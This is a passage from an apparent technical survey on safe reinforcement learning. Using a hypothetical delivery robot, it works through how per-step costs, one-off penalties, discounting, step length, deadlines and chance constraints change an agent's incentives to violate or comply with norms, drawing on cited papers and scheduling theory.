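Other models don't let the agent decide whether to stop a violation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), an agent that leaves the safe states incurs a cost of 1, then moves to a state that it can never leave and where it incurs no further cost. This turns a chance constraint into a limit on expected total cost. The model suits a crash that wrecks the robot, but for a robot in a fire lane, it would omit the choice the designer cares about, whether to drive out.

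Some violations end only when their effects are undone. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu et al., 2026) checks whether robot arms use excessive force or move a bystander object by more than 5 millimetres. A hard knock is soon over, but a salt shaker pushed aside stays there until something moves it back. A per-step cost would give the arm a reason to put the shaker back, if doing so cost less than leaving it. Putting it back does not improve the benchmark's severity index, which records only how deep the worst violation was.

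A per-step cost can also make the norm easier to learn. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that a count of violating states gives the agent a finer signal than a yes-or-no verdict. A robot that shortens its stay from ten minutes to nine gets a better score under a per-step cost but the same score under a one-off penalty. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) report that learning tended to stall when they trained a humanoid robot and a drone directly on a chance constraint, possibly because the signal was so sparse. They used a summed cost instead.

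### How discounting shrinks a long violation

The 13.03 in the third example would not grow much if the duty lasted longer. With a penalty of λ per step, an endless violation has a total discounted penalty of only λ/(1 − γ). For λ = 2, this limit is 20 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.8. At γ = 0.8, the robot would never accept a loss of 15 to leave the lane, even if it otherwise had to stay there forever. The same limit would reduce the 375 in *Aeolus Ocean* to about 25 for a ship with γ = 0.99.

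Discounting can distort budgets even more. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives a formula for turning an allowed share of violating steps into a discounted budget d:

d = share × (1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ),

where N is the length of the episode. For a share of 10 percent and γ = 0.99, the budget is about 10. The formula assumes that violations are spread evenly over the episode, which is not true of a robot that parks.

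A 10 percent limit should allow the robot to spend 100 steps of a 1,000-step episode in the lane. But a robot that parks there at the start uses up the discounted budget after 10 steps. If it stays out of the lane for the first 230 steps, it can park there for the remaining 770 and stay within the budget. An agent that learned to exploit this would spend more than three-quarters of the episode in violation.

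With a lower γ, a violation can even last forever. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (2018) tests a controller with γ = 0.9 and a budget of 3.5 on the discounted sum of its violation probabilities. The controller's sum was about 0.83, well within the budget. A controller that obeyed the constraint for ten steps and then broke it at every later step would also pass, with a discounted sum of 0.9^10/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 3.49.

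Mestres and colleagues calculate how much discounting weakens the guarantee from the summed cost that they use in place of a chance constraint. Without discounting, meeting their budget guarantees that the share of episodes with a violation is at most δ. With discounting, this bound rises to δ times the average of γ^(−k) over all steps k of the episode, counting from zero. Their humanoid makes 50 decisions a second for ten seconds, or 500 steps per episode. A limit of 1 percent would therefore become about 1.3 percent at γ = 0.999 and about 30 percent at γ = 0.99. These are worst cases, in which the violations come late in the episode, when discounting reduces their weight the most.

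One remedy is to discount during learning but not when checking the limit. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) suggests keeping two estimates of risk for each state, a discounted one for learning and an undiscounted one for checking whether the risk is too high. Tetteh and Fleming also train on discounted costs and evaluate on undiscounted totals. The undiscounted check should detect the robot that parks for 770 steps, but it does not give the robot an incentive to leave, because the robot still learns from the discounted costs.

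Discounting also weakens a penalty that comes long after the decision that caused it. Suppose the robot gains 5 by turning into a one-way alley that leads into the fire lane 20 steps later. With γ = 0.9, a one-off penalty in the lane has to exceed 5/0.9^20 ≈ 41.1 to deter the turn, while a penalty at the turn only has to exceed 5. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) analyses more generally how penalties depend on discounting and the time to failure, and likewise recommends penalising the earlier failure when one leads to another.

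### The length of a step

The ten steps in the third example had no stated length. If the designer halves the step length, the same period contains 20 steps. Without discounting, the total penalty for staying in the lane would then rise from 20 to 40, unless the designer also halved the penalty per step. With discounting, the designer would need to adjust γ as well.

| Change | Steps left | Cost per step | γ per step | Cost of staying | Against 15 for leaving |
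|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 2 | 0.9 | 13.03 | Stays |
| Shorter steps only | 20 | 2 | 0.9 | 17.57 | Leaves |
| Cost rescaled | 20 | 1 | 0.9 | 8.78 | Stays |
| Cost and γ rescaled | 20 | 1 | 0.949 | 12.69 | Stays |

Shortening the steps makes the robot leave, even though the lane and the duty are unchanged. Rescaling only the penalty overcorrects, because the robot now discounts twice as often in the same amount of time.

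The last row follows a rule for changing the step length from *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019). If the new step is δt times as long as the old one, the reward or cost per step is multiplied by δt and γ becomes γ^δt. Halving the step therefore changes γ from 0.9 to the square root of 0.9, about 0.949. Tallec and colleagues warn that if γ stays fixed, the agent becomes more short-sighted as its steps get shorter.

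The match between 13.03 and 12.69 is only approximate. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis and Sutton, 2024) treats the discounted sum over steps as an approximation to a total in continuous time. Here that total would be 12.36. In the paper's tests on random signals, the error generally grew with step length. The paper also states the discount factor per second instead of per step. A factor of 0.5 per second is less extreme than it sounds, since it amounts to about 0.98 per step for a robot that acts every 30 milliseconds.

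The rescaling rule applies to amounts that build up over time, not to lump sums such as the 15 for leaving or a one-off penalty. If the designer halved a one-off penalty along with the step, it would be a weaker deterrent for the robot.

Tallec and colleagues found that deep Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, collapses when steps are very short, even with the penalty and γ rescaled. One more step in the lane then changes the total so little that errors in the estimates can hide the difference. The robot could therefore fail to learn to leave the lane even with a correctly scaled penalty.

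Budgets in steps also need converting. A hard budget of two steps has to become four if the steps are half as long. Mestres and colleagues run their humanoid's policy 50 times a second and their drone's 100 times, so one second of violation is 50 steps for the humanoid and 100 for the drone. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) avoids the conversion by measuring the share of time in violation. Halving the step doesn't change this share, except when the more frequent checks catch brief violations that would otherwise be missed.

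### Charging for each new stretch

A designer can also penalize each continuous period of violation instead of each step. Ten one-minute visits to the lane then incur ten times the penalty of a single ten-minute stay, so the penalty discourages the robot from re-entering the lane but not from staying there.

Penalizing each stretch can even make violations longer. In the first example, a per-step penalty of 2.5 led the robot to make three one-step visits. If the designer applies the same penalty once per stretch, the robot enters at step 1 and stays for all six steps, for a total of 16 − 2.5 = 13.5. If it left at step 2, it would give up a gain of 1 and incur another penalty of 2.5 when it returned.

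The robot may stay in the lane even when it has nothing to do there. Suppose it loses 1 instead of gaining 1 for being there at each of steps 2 and 4. Staying throughout then gives a total of 12 − 2.5 = 9.5. If it left for those two steps, it would gain 14, but three fees of 2.5 would reduce its total to 6.5. The designer meant the fee as a deterrent, but it makes waiting in the lane between errands worthwhile.

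Combining the fee with a per-step cost can prevent this. The robot will leave during a gap if the per-step cost it saves, minus any gain it gives up, exceeds the fee for returning. With the original gains, a per-step cost of 2.5 and a fee of 1, leaving for a step worth 1 saves a net 1.5, more than the fee. The robot then enters only at steps 3 and 5. The gain of 3 at step 1 no longer covers the 3.5 charged for a separate visit.

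The wording of a reward function does not always show whether a penalty applies once per violation or at every time step the violation lasts. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes a penalty of 0.75 for each collision or off-road event, after which the car can keep driving. Its formula subtracts 0.75 whenever an off-road indicator equals 1. If the indicator stays at 1 while the car is off the road, the penalty for ten steps there is 7.5, far more than the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. If it equals 1 only at the step when the car leaves the road, the penalty is 0.75, and a shortcut across the grass could be worth taking.

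*Risk-Triggered Search* (2026) uses separate tests for re-entry and for staying. In one of its simulated tasks, a disc must not push into obstacles. An episode counts as violating if the disc goes too deep in a single step, if its added depth over the episode exceeds about one pixel, or if it overlaps an obstacle for three steps in a row. Only increases in overlap count as added depth, so a disc adds to the total when it backs out and pushes in again, but not when it stays still. A disc that stays still inside an obstacle instead violates the three-step limit. Because this limit is counted in steps, halving the step length would halve the time that the disc may stay.

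## Calculations for deadlines

The delivery robot can break the fire-lane norm at any minute of its shift, but the duty to deliver by noon only at noon. If the ward still needs the parcel, though, the robot remains late until it arrives. The designer can therefore penalize the robot for missing the deadline, for each minute it is late, or for both. The robot examples again use invented numbers and assume that the robot has finished learning.

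To penalize lateness, the designer needs to know which duties are still in force as well as which have been violated. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk label each moment with both. The duty label disappears once the agent performs the duty, even if it does so late. The violation label appears after the deadline and stays for good, because it remains true that the agent missed the deadline. If the designer penalized every step with a violation label, the robot would still be penalized after a late delivery and would gain nothing by making one. The agent is late only at steps with both labels. A duty that lapses at its deadline, like the one to deliver a wedding cake, has no such steps.

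### Reasons to deliver late

Suppose it is 11:40 and the robot can reach the ward before noon. It could also run another errand first, worth 15, and arrive at 12:10, or ignore the parcel and spend the rest of the shift on errands worth 40. The shift ends at 13:00, so a parcel that never arrives is late for 60 minutes. The table gives the robot's undiscounted total for each plan. The last column is for a day when a blocked corridor keeps the robot from arriving by noon.

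| Penalty | On time | Ten minutes late | Never | Choice | Choice if the corridor is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 at noon | 0 | −15 | 10 | Never | Never |
| 50 at noon | 0 | −35 | −10 | On time | Never |
| 1 per late minute | 0 | 5 | −20 | Late | Late |
| 30 at noon and 1 per late minute | 0 | −25 | −50 | On time | Late |

A one-off penalty is the same whether the parcel arrives at 12:10 or 13:00, so a robot that is going to be late anyway does best to take the larger gain and never deliver. Raising the penalty to 50 makes the robot deliver on time when it can, but on the day the corridor is blocked, the ward still gets no parcel.

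The penalty per minute has the opposite weakness. It always gives the robot a reason to deliver, but the penalty for ten late minutes is only 10 and the errand is worth 15, so the robot chooses to be late. A rate of 2 would prevent that here, though the robot would still arrive a minute late for any gain above 2. When both penalties are used, the one at noon deters small delays, and the one per minute gives the robot a reason to deliver promptly even after it misses the deadline.

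That second incentive fades towards the end of the shift, as it did for leaving the fire lane. Suppose the robot is already late, needs ten more minutes to deliver and would miss errands worth 8. At a charge of 1 per minute, it loses 18 by delivering and 1 for each minute left until 13:00 by never delivering. It therefore gives up on the parcel from 12:42. An extra charge of more than 8 at 13:00 for a parcel still aboard would make it deliver whenever it still has time.

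*Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) uses a pure one-off penalty in a planner for disaster relief. One norm obliges the agent to stop water distribution within 2 time units of detecting poison, with a penalty of 10 for a violation. A plan's score is the value of the goals it achieves minus the fixed penalty for each norm it violates. Stopping the water three units late therefore incurs the same penalty as never stopping it. Detecting poison again creates a second duty with its own deadline and penalty of 10, so an agent that missed the first deadline has a new reason to act.

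Their definitions also show two ways in which the phrase "by noon" is ambiguous. First, the agent may have to finish the action before the deadline or only start it. For a duty to block a road, Shams and colleagues require the agent to finish, because the road stays open until then. Second, the plan may end before the deadline. Shams and colleagues rule this out by assumption, but without that assumption the designer has to decide how to count a duty that is still pending when the plan ends. If it counts as fulfilled, a robot that can end its own shift can always avoid missing a noon deadline by stopping at 11:59.

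### A penalty twenty steps away

Discounting weakens the penalty for a distant deadline, just as it weakened the fire-lane penalty at the end of the one-way alley. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 50 due in 20 steps is worth

50 × 0.9^20 ≈ 6.08

now. The robot will not give up more than 6.08 today to meet that deadline. The same penalty is worth more to it as the deadline approaches:

| Steps until the deadline | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
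|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present value of a penalty of 50 | 6.08 | 10.29 | 17.43 | 29.52 | 45.00 |

This would be harmless if the robot could always leave the work until the last step. But suppose it has to turn down an errand worth 10 when it sets off. It will make a delivery that takes 15 steps, because the penalty is worth 10.29 at the latest possible departure, but not one that takes 16 steps, because the penalty is then worth only 9.27. Patients in distant wards would go without their parcels, even though the designer set the same penalty for every ward.

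Penalizing each step of lateness does not solve this problem. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 5 per step that starts at the deadline and never ends has a discounted total of 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 at the deadline, or 6.08 when discounted to twenty steps earlier. The two penalties therefore have the same effect on a robot deciding in advance whether to skip the delivery altogether. They differ only for a robot that could deliver late.

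One remedy is to leave the norm's cost undiscounted, so that a cost of 50 counts as 50 however far in the future it falls. The common practice is to discount both the objective and the constraints, as *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2018) does with a single discount factor, and as *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) also does. A designer who discounts only the reward needs a separate value function for the norm. The task also needs a fixed end, or the cost of a parcel that never arrives grows without limit.

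A less obvious drawback is that the robot's plans can change just because time passes. Suppose that in 20 steps it will be able to gain a reward of 60 by missing a deadline, with a penalty of 50. At present, the discounted reward is worth about 7.3 and the undiscounted penalty is 50, so the robot plans to meet the deadline. After 20 steps, the reward is worth 60, and a robot that always discounts from the current step will miss the deadline. The designer can prevent this by always discounting rewards from the start of the shift. The penalty then grows relative to the discounted rewards as the shift goes on, and the robot's policy has to depend on how much time has passed. Discounting neither rewards nor penalties also prevents the change of plan, but then the robot no longer prefers to get its other rewards early.

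The other remedy is a larger penalty. For a penalty 20 steps away to have a discounted value of 50, it has to be 50/0.9^20 ≈ 411. For a deadline 40 steps away it has to be about 3,383, so the designer has to set a different penalty for each length of notice. A penalty that is right at the start also becomes far too large as the deadline approaches. One step before the deadline, the penalty of 411 has a discounted value of 370, and the robot would give up almost anything else it values to be on time.

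Discounted budgets have the same weakness as discounted penalties. With a budget of 10, the robot could plan from the start to miss a deadline 20 steps away, because the miss uses up only 6.08. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proposes a constraint that would rule this out by capping the expected discounted cost from each point onward, after every history that the agent might reach. With 15 steps to go, a certain miss has an onward cost of 10.29, which breaks the limit. The constraint is strict when the robot has bad luck. If a corridor is suddenly blocked and the robot is certain to miss a deadline ten steps away, its onward cost is 17.43 whatever it does. The designer would have to set a higher threshold for that state, which the model allows.

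### The time left

With a deadline, the right action depends on the time. A robot carrying a parcel and standing at a lift may have time for another errand at 11:30 but not at 11:58. If its state contains only its position and the parcel, it has to treat the two times alike.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with an agent that can stay where it is for no reward or jump once for a reward of 1. After the jump, it loses 1 at every step until the episode ends. The best policy is to jump at the last step. An agent that cannot tell how much time is left cannot learn this, so its best policy is never to jump.

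In a second example, an agent on a small grid has three steps to reach a goal worth 50 or 20, and each move subtracts 1 from its reward. The agent with a clock learned to stay put when it was too far from both goals. The agent without one always headed for the nearest goal, because its estimates averaged over moments with and without enough time left. Similarly, a robot without a clock could work on a delivery that is worthless if late, even when it can no longer arrive on time.

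A clock also lets an agent take more risk as time runs out. In a third example, a car is stuck in a slow queue. Waiting moves it forward one place with probability 0.5, while overtaking does so with probability 0.8 but causes a collision with probability 0.1. Pardo and colleagues found that an agent with a clock adapted its overtaking to the time left. If the car is one place from the exit with one step left, overtaking is better because it succeeds with probability 0.8, against 0.5 for waiting. With two steps left, waiting first and then overtaking if necessary succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, while overtaking at once, and again if necessary, succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. These figures ignore discounting and assume that the car stays where it is if it neither advances nor collides.

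An inflated penalty can lead the robot to take a bad risk close to its deadline. Suppose it faces the same odds with one step left, and the penalty for a collision is 1,000. Overtaking lowers the chance of missing the deadline by 0.3 and raises the chance of a collision by 0.1, so it is the better choice only if the penalty for a miss is above about 333. The robot therefore waits if that penalty is 50, but overtakes if it has been raised to 411 to make up for 20 steps of discounting.

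Including the time left in the learner's input matters even more without a discount. On simulated control tasks, Pardo and colleagues found that a standard learning method often diverged at γ = 1 without this input, because the same state led to very different undiscounted totals depending on the time left.

The robot's input must include the time left until the end of the shift as well as until noon, because the time left in the shift determined when it gave up on a late parcel. But a training episode can end before the duty does, since designers sometimes cut training into short episodes only to give the agent more varied experience. Pardo and colleagues recommend then adding the agent's own estimate of the rewards that would have followed the cut. Without that estimate, a robot trained on four-hour episodes would learn that lateness is no longer penalized after 13:00, even if the ward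 is still waiting.

The number of states can stay finite even when the state includes a clock. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to a reward function that can combine lump sums with penalties that build up during a delay. Clock readings above the largest number in the rules all have the same effect, so one value can represent them. In the paper's example of a taxi that must pick up a passenger within 14 time units, readings of 15 and 50 have the same effect.

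### Several deadlines at once

A robot with several parcels may have to decide which will be late. Scheduling theory has compared ways to score such decisions since the 1950s. *Elements of Scheduling* (Lenstra and Shmoys, 2020), a collection of chapters from an unfinished textbook, uses "deadline" only for a time limit that a schedule must not break. A limit that a job can miss for a penalty is a "due date". The robot's noon deadline is therefore a due date when lateness is penalized rather than forbidden.

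If job j finishes at time C_j and has due date d_j, its lateness is C_j − d_j, which is negative for an early job. Its tardiness equals its lateness if the job is late and is zero otherwise. Three common scores are the number of late jobs, the total tardiness and the maximum lateness. Counting late jobs corresponds to a one-off penalty for each missed deadline, while total tardiness corresponds to a penalty for every step a job is late. Maximum lateness depends only on the worst job.

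Suppose the robot has three deliveries and can make only one at a time. Delivery A takes 6 minutes and is due at minute 6. Deliveries B and C take 3 minutes each and are both due at minute 8. In the order A-B-C, they finish at minutes 6, 9 and 12, so B is 1 minute late and C is 4 minutes late. In the order B-C-A, B and C are on time, and A is 6 minutes late.

| Order | Late jobs | Total tardiness | Maximum lateness |
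|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| B-C-A | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| B-A-C | 2 | 7 | 4 |

B and C are interchangeable, so these rows cover every possible order. A robot penalized only for missed deadlines chooses B-C-A, and one penalized only for late minutes chooses A-B-C. If the penalty is K for each missed deadline and λ for each late minute, the total penalty is 2K + 5λ for A-B-C and K + 6λ for B-C-A, so the robot puts A last whenever K is greater than λ.

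The Moore-Hodgson algorithm finds an order with the fewest late jobs. It goes through the jobs in order of due date and adds each to the end of the schedule. If the new job would finish late, the algorithm removes the longest job accepted so far, which may be the new one. Here it accepts A, which finishes at minute 6. Adding B would bring the total to 9 minutes, past B's due date of 8, so it removes A, the longer job. B and C together then take 6 minutes, and both stay.

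The rejected jobs go at the end of the schedule in any order. In his chapter on late jobs in the book edited by Lenstra and Shmoys, Eugene Lawler notes that a late job "might as well be arbitrarily late". If the robot made delivery A another hundred minutes late, the number of late jobs would remain 1, but total tardiness would rise from 6 to 106 minutes.

Removing the longest job makes sense because every late job counts the same and the longest one frees the most time. *Moore's Greedy Algorithm for Minimizing the Number of Late Jobs* (Menezes and Plaxton, 2026) studies a related method from Moore's original 1968 paper. It considers jobs from shortest to longest and accepts each one if all the accepted jobs can still be on time. This also maximizes the number of on-time jobs, and it does so with the least total work. Under either method, when the robot can't make every delivery on time,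 the long ones tend to be late. A flat penalty per missed deadline can therefore disadvantage distant wards even without discounting.

A designer can give important deliveries a larger penalty, but this makes the best schedule harder to find. Lenstra and Shmoys illustrate this with a story about planes that are circling a foggy airport and might run out of fuel. Minimising the number of crashed planes is easy. Minimising the number of deaths, which weights each plane by the people aboard, is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. When all the due dates are equal, the weighted problem is the knapsack problem from the fire-lane budget.

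The robot can minimize maximum lateness by making the deliveries in order of due date. This is the earliest-due-date rule, which J. R. Jackson published in 1955. It works because swapping two adjacent jobs cannot raise the maximum lateness if the one with the later due date comes first. After the swap, the job with the earlier due date finishes sooner. The other job finishes when the pair used to finish, but its due date is later, so its lateness is no greater than that of the earlier-due job before the swap. Repeated swaps lead to the order of due dates, which is A-B-C in the example.

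The rule does not need to know how long the jobs take. It also meets every due date if any order can, so the choice between the three scores matters only when some job has to be late. A delivery robot may not fit these results exactly, because they assume that a job takes the same time wherever it comes in the order, but the robot's time to reach a ward depends on where it was before.

No such simple rule minimizes total tardiness, and the problem is also NP-hard when jobs are weighted by importance. A common rule of thumb is to choose the job with the smallest modified due date, which is the later of its due date and the earliest time it could now finish. For the three deliveries, this gives the order A-B-C, which minimizes total tardiness.

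The number of late jobs suits duties that are worthless when late, such as delivering the patient's sandwich. Total tardiness suits duties that must still be done after the deadline, such as delivering the ward's drug. Maximum lateness also suits these duties if the aim is to keep anyone from waiting very long, but helping anyone except the person who waits longest does not reduce it. For example, the orders A-B-C and B-A-C have the same maximum lateness of 4 minutes, although B-A-C has two more minutes of total tardiness.

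Some duties fall in between because performing them partly late still has some value. If the robot has to move ten crates by noon and moves eight, the ward can use those eight. Lawler's chapter for Lenstra and Shmoys also mentions a measure that fits this case, late work, which counts only the part of a job done after its due date. In the example, late work is 4 minutes for A-B-C and 6 for B-C-A. Once a whole job is late, further delay adds nothing to its late work, so under this measure the robot has no reason to hurry with a job it has not started by its due date.

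A robot with both kinds of duty can have a separate penalty for each. Suppose A is the sandwich, with a penalty of K if it is late, and B and C are drugs, each with a penalty of 1 per minute late. Delivering in the order A-B-C gives a total penalty of 5, and delivering only the drugs gives a penalty of K. The robot should therefore bring the sandwich on time if K is above 5. Otherwise, it should not bring the sandwich at all.

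## Theorems on penalties, expected budgets and chance constraints

The robot calculations compared ways of counting violations in a few small cases. Theorems can show whether one way of counting can replace another in every case. This matters in practice because standard learning methods are built for sums of rewards and costs, and the probability of at least one violation is not such a sum.

Wachi and colleagues define two ways that one constraint can replace another. A designer can transform an old constraint into a new one if, for every setting of the old constraint, some setting of the new one allows exactly the same policies. The new constraint is a conservative approximation if the old one also allows every policy that the new one allows. This definition doesn't limit how many other policies the new constraint may rule out, so even a constraint that no policy can satisfy would qualify.

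### A penalty per step and a cap on the average

Let R be the total reward in an episode and N the number of violating steps. An expected budget asks for the highest E[R] among policies with E[N] ≤ d. The Lagrangian, a standard tool for optimisation under constraints, moves the limit into the objective:

L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ·(E[N] − d) = E[Σ (r_t − λ·c_t)] + λ·d.

The term λ·d is the same for every policy, so for a fixed λ, maximizing L is the same as maximizing reward with a per-step cost of λ if rewards and costs have the same discount factor.

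If a policy is the best one under a penalty of λ per violating step, and it violates the norm on d steps per episode on average, then it is also the best policy under an expected budget of d. A better policy within that budget would earn more reward with no more violations on average, so it would also score higher under the penalty.

But there may be no λ whose best policy uses exactly the budget d. Suppose d = 1 and the agent has two policies. X earns 10 with no violating steps, and Y earns 18 with four violating steps in every episode. The agent may choose between X and Y at random before each episode. If it plays Y in a share p of episodes, it averages 4p violating steps and a reward of 10 + 8p. The budget limits p to 25 percent, so the highest average reward is 12.

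| Per-step cost λ | Total for X | Total for Y | Best choice | Maximum of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 | Y | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | X, Y or any mixture | 12 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | X | 13 |

No fixed penalty makes the 25 percent mixture the unique best choice. If the penalty is below 2, the agent always plays Y and uses four times the budget. If it is above 2, the agent never plays Y and misses out on 2 units of reward. At exactly 2, every mixture has the same total, so the agent has no reason to prefer the 25 percent mixture.

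The penalty still gives the right value. The maximum of L is never lower than the reward of a policy within the budget, because L subtracts zero or a negative amount for such a policy. Here the lowest maximum, as the penalty varies, is 12, which equals the reward of the best mixture. This equality is called strong duality.

Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, prove strong duality for a chance constraint. Their geometric argument uses only two averages per policy, so it also works for the robot's budget. Each policy is a point on a graph of average reward against average number of violations, and choosing at random between two policies can produce any point on the line between them. The agent never needs to mix more than two deterministic policies, because every point that random choice can produce lies on a line between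 two of them. Without mixing, the best policy within the budget in the example is X, which falls 2 short of the 12 in the table.

Their algorithm repeatedly halves the range of possible penalties, ending with one policy that is slightly too risky and another that is safe enough. It then mixes the two in the proportion that just meets the limit.

Another solution is to keep changing the penalty. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) also gives an example in which no weighted sum of rewards produces the best policy. Its method makes λ part of the agent's state and keeps updating it while the agent acts. With X and Y, suppose that after each episode λ rises by 0.1 for every violating step over the budget, or falls by 0.1 for every step under it. Starting at 1.95, the agent plays Y and λ rises to 2.25. It then plays X three times,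 and λ falls back to 1.95. This cycle repeats, so the agent plays Y in exactly one episode out of four, although λ never settles.

A suitable fixed penalty can be hard to find even when one exists. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) points out that the weight on safety has no straightforward relation to the probability of staying safe. A very large weight can produce an agent that is safe only because it never does its task.

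### From a count of steps to a probability

Dynamic programming finds a policy by working backwards from the end of the episode, adding each step's reward or cost to the value of what follows. This doesn't work directly for the probability of any violation, because the tenth minute in the fire lane adds nothing to it if there has already been a first. Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2015), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, describe this obstacle. They got round it by limiting the expected number of violating steps instead, the same replacement as in the fire-lane calculations. It rests on the union bound, also called Boole's inequality:

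P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N].

To prove it, let I be 1 if an episode contains a violation and 0 if it does not. Then I is never larger than N, so its average, P(N ≥ 1), is never larger than E[N]. The proof does not require violations at different steps to be independent.

As policy B showed, the bound can be far from exact. Episodes without a violation add nothing to the average count, so

E[N] = P(N ≥ 1) · E[N | N ≥ 1].

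The last factor is the mean number of violating steps in episodes that contain a violation. The bound is exact when this factor is 1. The substitute is therefore most conservative for lasting violations, and it gets stricter when the designer shortens the steps.

In the example with X and Y, a chance constraint of 25 percent allows Y in a quarter of episodes, for an average reward of 12. The substitute allows an average of 0.25 violating steps per episode, so the agent can play Y in only one episode out of 16, for an average reward of 10.5.

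Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues measured the loss from the union bound on a simulated vehicle whose lowest-cost positions lay inside a forbidden area. To guarantee a 10 percent chance of staying out, the method of Ono and colleagues produced a policy with a cost of 4,113. When Schmid and colleagues kept that method's per-step penalties but calculated the resulting probability exactly, the cost fell to 3,330. Their own exact method reduced it to 1,522. The union bound therefore raises the cost both by overstating the risk of a given policy and by favouring the wrong policies. This loss disappears as the required probability of safety approaches 100 percent, if the agent can reach that level.

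A larger per-step penalty does not always lead to the safer policy. In a three-step example from the same paper, one policy becomes unsafe at the start with probability 0.1 and remains so for all three steps. Another becomes unsafe only at the last step, with probability 0.2. The first policy is half as likely to cause a violation, but its expected number of violating steps is 0.3, compared with 0.2 for the second. If the policies are otherwise equal, the agent chooses the second at any penalty above zero. That is a mistake if the designer wants to limit the share of episodes with a violation, but not if the harm grows with every violating step.

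### Spreading the allowance over an episode

Mestres and colleagues build the allowance δ into the cost of each step. For an episode of T + 1 steps, they charge 1 − δ/(T + 1) for an unsafe step and −δ/(T + 1) for a safe one. Every step thus earns a credit of δ/(T + 1), and an unsafe step also costs 1. The total for an episode is

N − δ.

Requiring its average to be at most zero means E[N] ≤ δ, and the union bound then gives the chance constraint.

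Suppose the delivery robot has a 240-step shift and δ is 5 percent. A clean shift has a total of −0.05, and a shift with one violating minute has a total of 0.95. It takes 19 clean shifts to offset a shift with one violating minute, but 399 to offset a shift with 20. The converse therefore fails, because a robot that parks for 20 minutes on one shift in 20 meets the 5 percent chance constraint, yet its average total is 0.95, which is above zero.

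Paternain and colleagues had already proved the undiscounted version, and their theorem shows why the allowance per step has to be so small. They limit the average share of steps that are unsafe. Any policy that meets a chance constraint of δ has an unsafe share of at most δ. But the reverse is not true, since a robot that spends 12 minutes of every 240-minute shift in the lane has an unsafe share of 5 percent and a violation on every shift. Tightening the limit on the share to δ/(T + 1) restores the guarantee. The two directions together give

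E[N]/(T + 1) ≤ P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N].

For a given average count of violating steps, the probability that an episode contains a violation is lowest when every violation lasts the whole episode and highest when each episode with a violation has only one violating step. In long episodes, these two probabilities are far apart, so the average count alone gives little information about how many episodes contain a violation.

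The theorem assumes that some policy violates the norm in at most a fraction δ/(T + 1) of episodes, because otherwise the tightened limit could be impossible to meet. For the robot, this means at most one shift in 4,800.

With discounting, as in the humanoid example, the worst-case probability of a violation rises from δ to δ·κ, where κ is the average of γ^(−k) over k = 0 to T. Mestres and colleagues also show that the excess over δ is no more than

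δ·T·(1 − γ)/(2γ^T),

which vanishes as γ approaches 1.

The delivery robot can reach this worst case by entering the lane only in the last minute of its shift. With γ = 0.99, it could enter then on about 21 percent of shifts and still pass a test meant to enforce 5 percent. The designer can restore the guarantee by dividing the credit per step by κ, which is about 4.2 here. But this makes the limit much stricter for early violations, so a robot that entered only in the first minute could do so on less than half a percent of shifts.

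In their experiments, Mestres and colleagues kept the discount and reduced the credit for safe states near the edge of the safe region, because training went better that way. Reducing the credit doesn't weaken the guarantee, since it can only raise the cost of an episode.

### Remembering the first violation

A designer can avoid the union bound by adding one bit of memory to the state. Let m_t be 1 if the agent has violated the norm at any step up to t, and 0 otherwise:

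m_t = max(m_{t−1}, c_t), with m = 0 before the first step.

Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues use the mirror image of this bit, which is 1 as long as the agent has stayed safe. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) adds the same bit to the state. The first violation happens at the step where

c_t·(1 − m_{t−1}) = 1.

This can happen only once in an episode, so the signal sums to 1 over the episode if there was any violation and 0 otherwise. (The formula for counting stretches is similar, but it looks back only one step.) A one-off penalty is therefore K times the violation signal, and a chance constraint is an expected budget of δ on that signal. With the bit in the state, a designer can convert a chance constraint into an expected budget exactly, without the loss from the union bound.

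The Lagrangian also links a one-off penalty to a chance constraint, just as it links a per-step cost to an expected budget. Mixing is also still needed. With X and Y, the agent always plays Y if K is below 8 and never plays it if K is above 8, so no fixed K singles out the best policy for a limit of 25 percent. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adjusts the multiplier on the probability during training instead of fixing it in advance.

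After the first violation, m stays at 1 and the signal stays at 0 for the rest of the episode. From then on, the agent's value function includes only its other rewards, so its best policy is the one it would follow if the norm did not exist. The agent loses its incentive to comply because the penalty applies only once, and it can act on this because the bit m records whether the penalty has been applied. Without m, a robot in the fire lane cannot tell whether it has already been penalized, so it must behave the same way in both cases.

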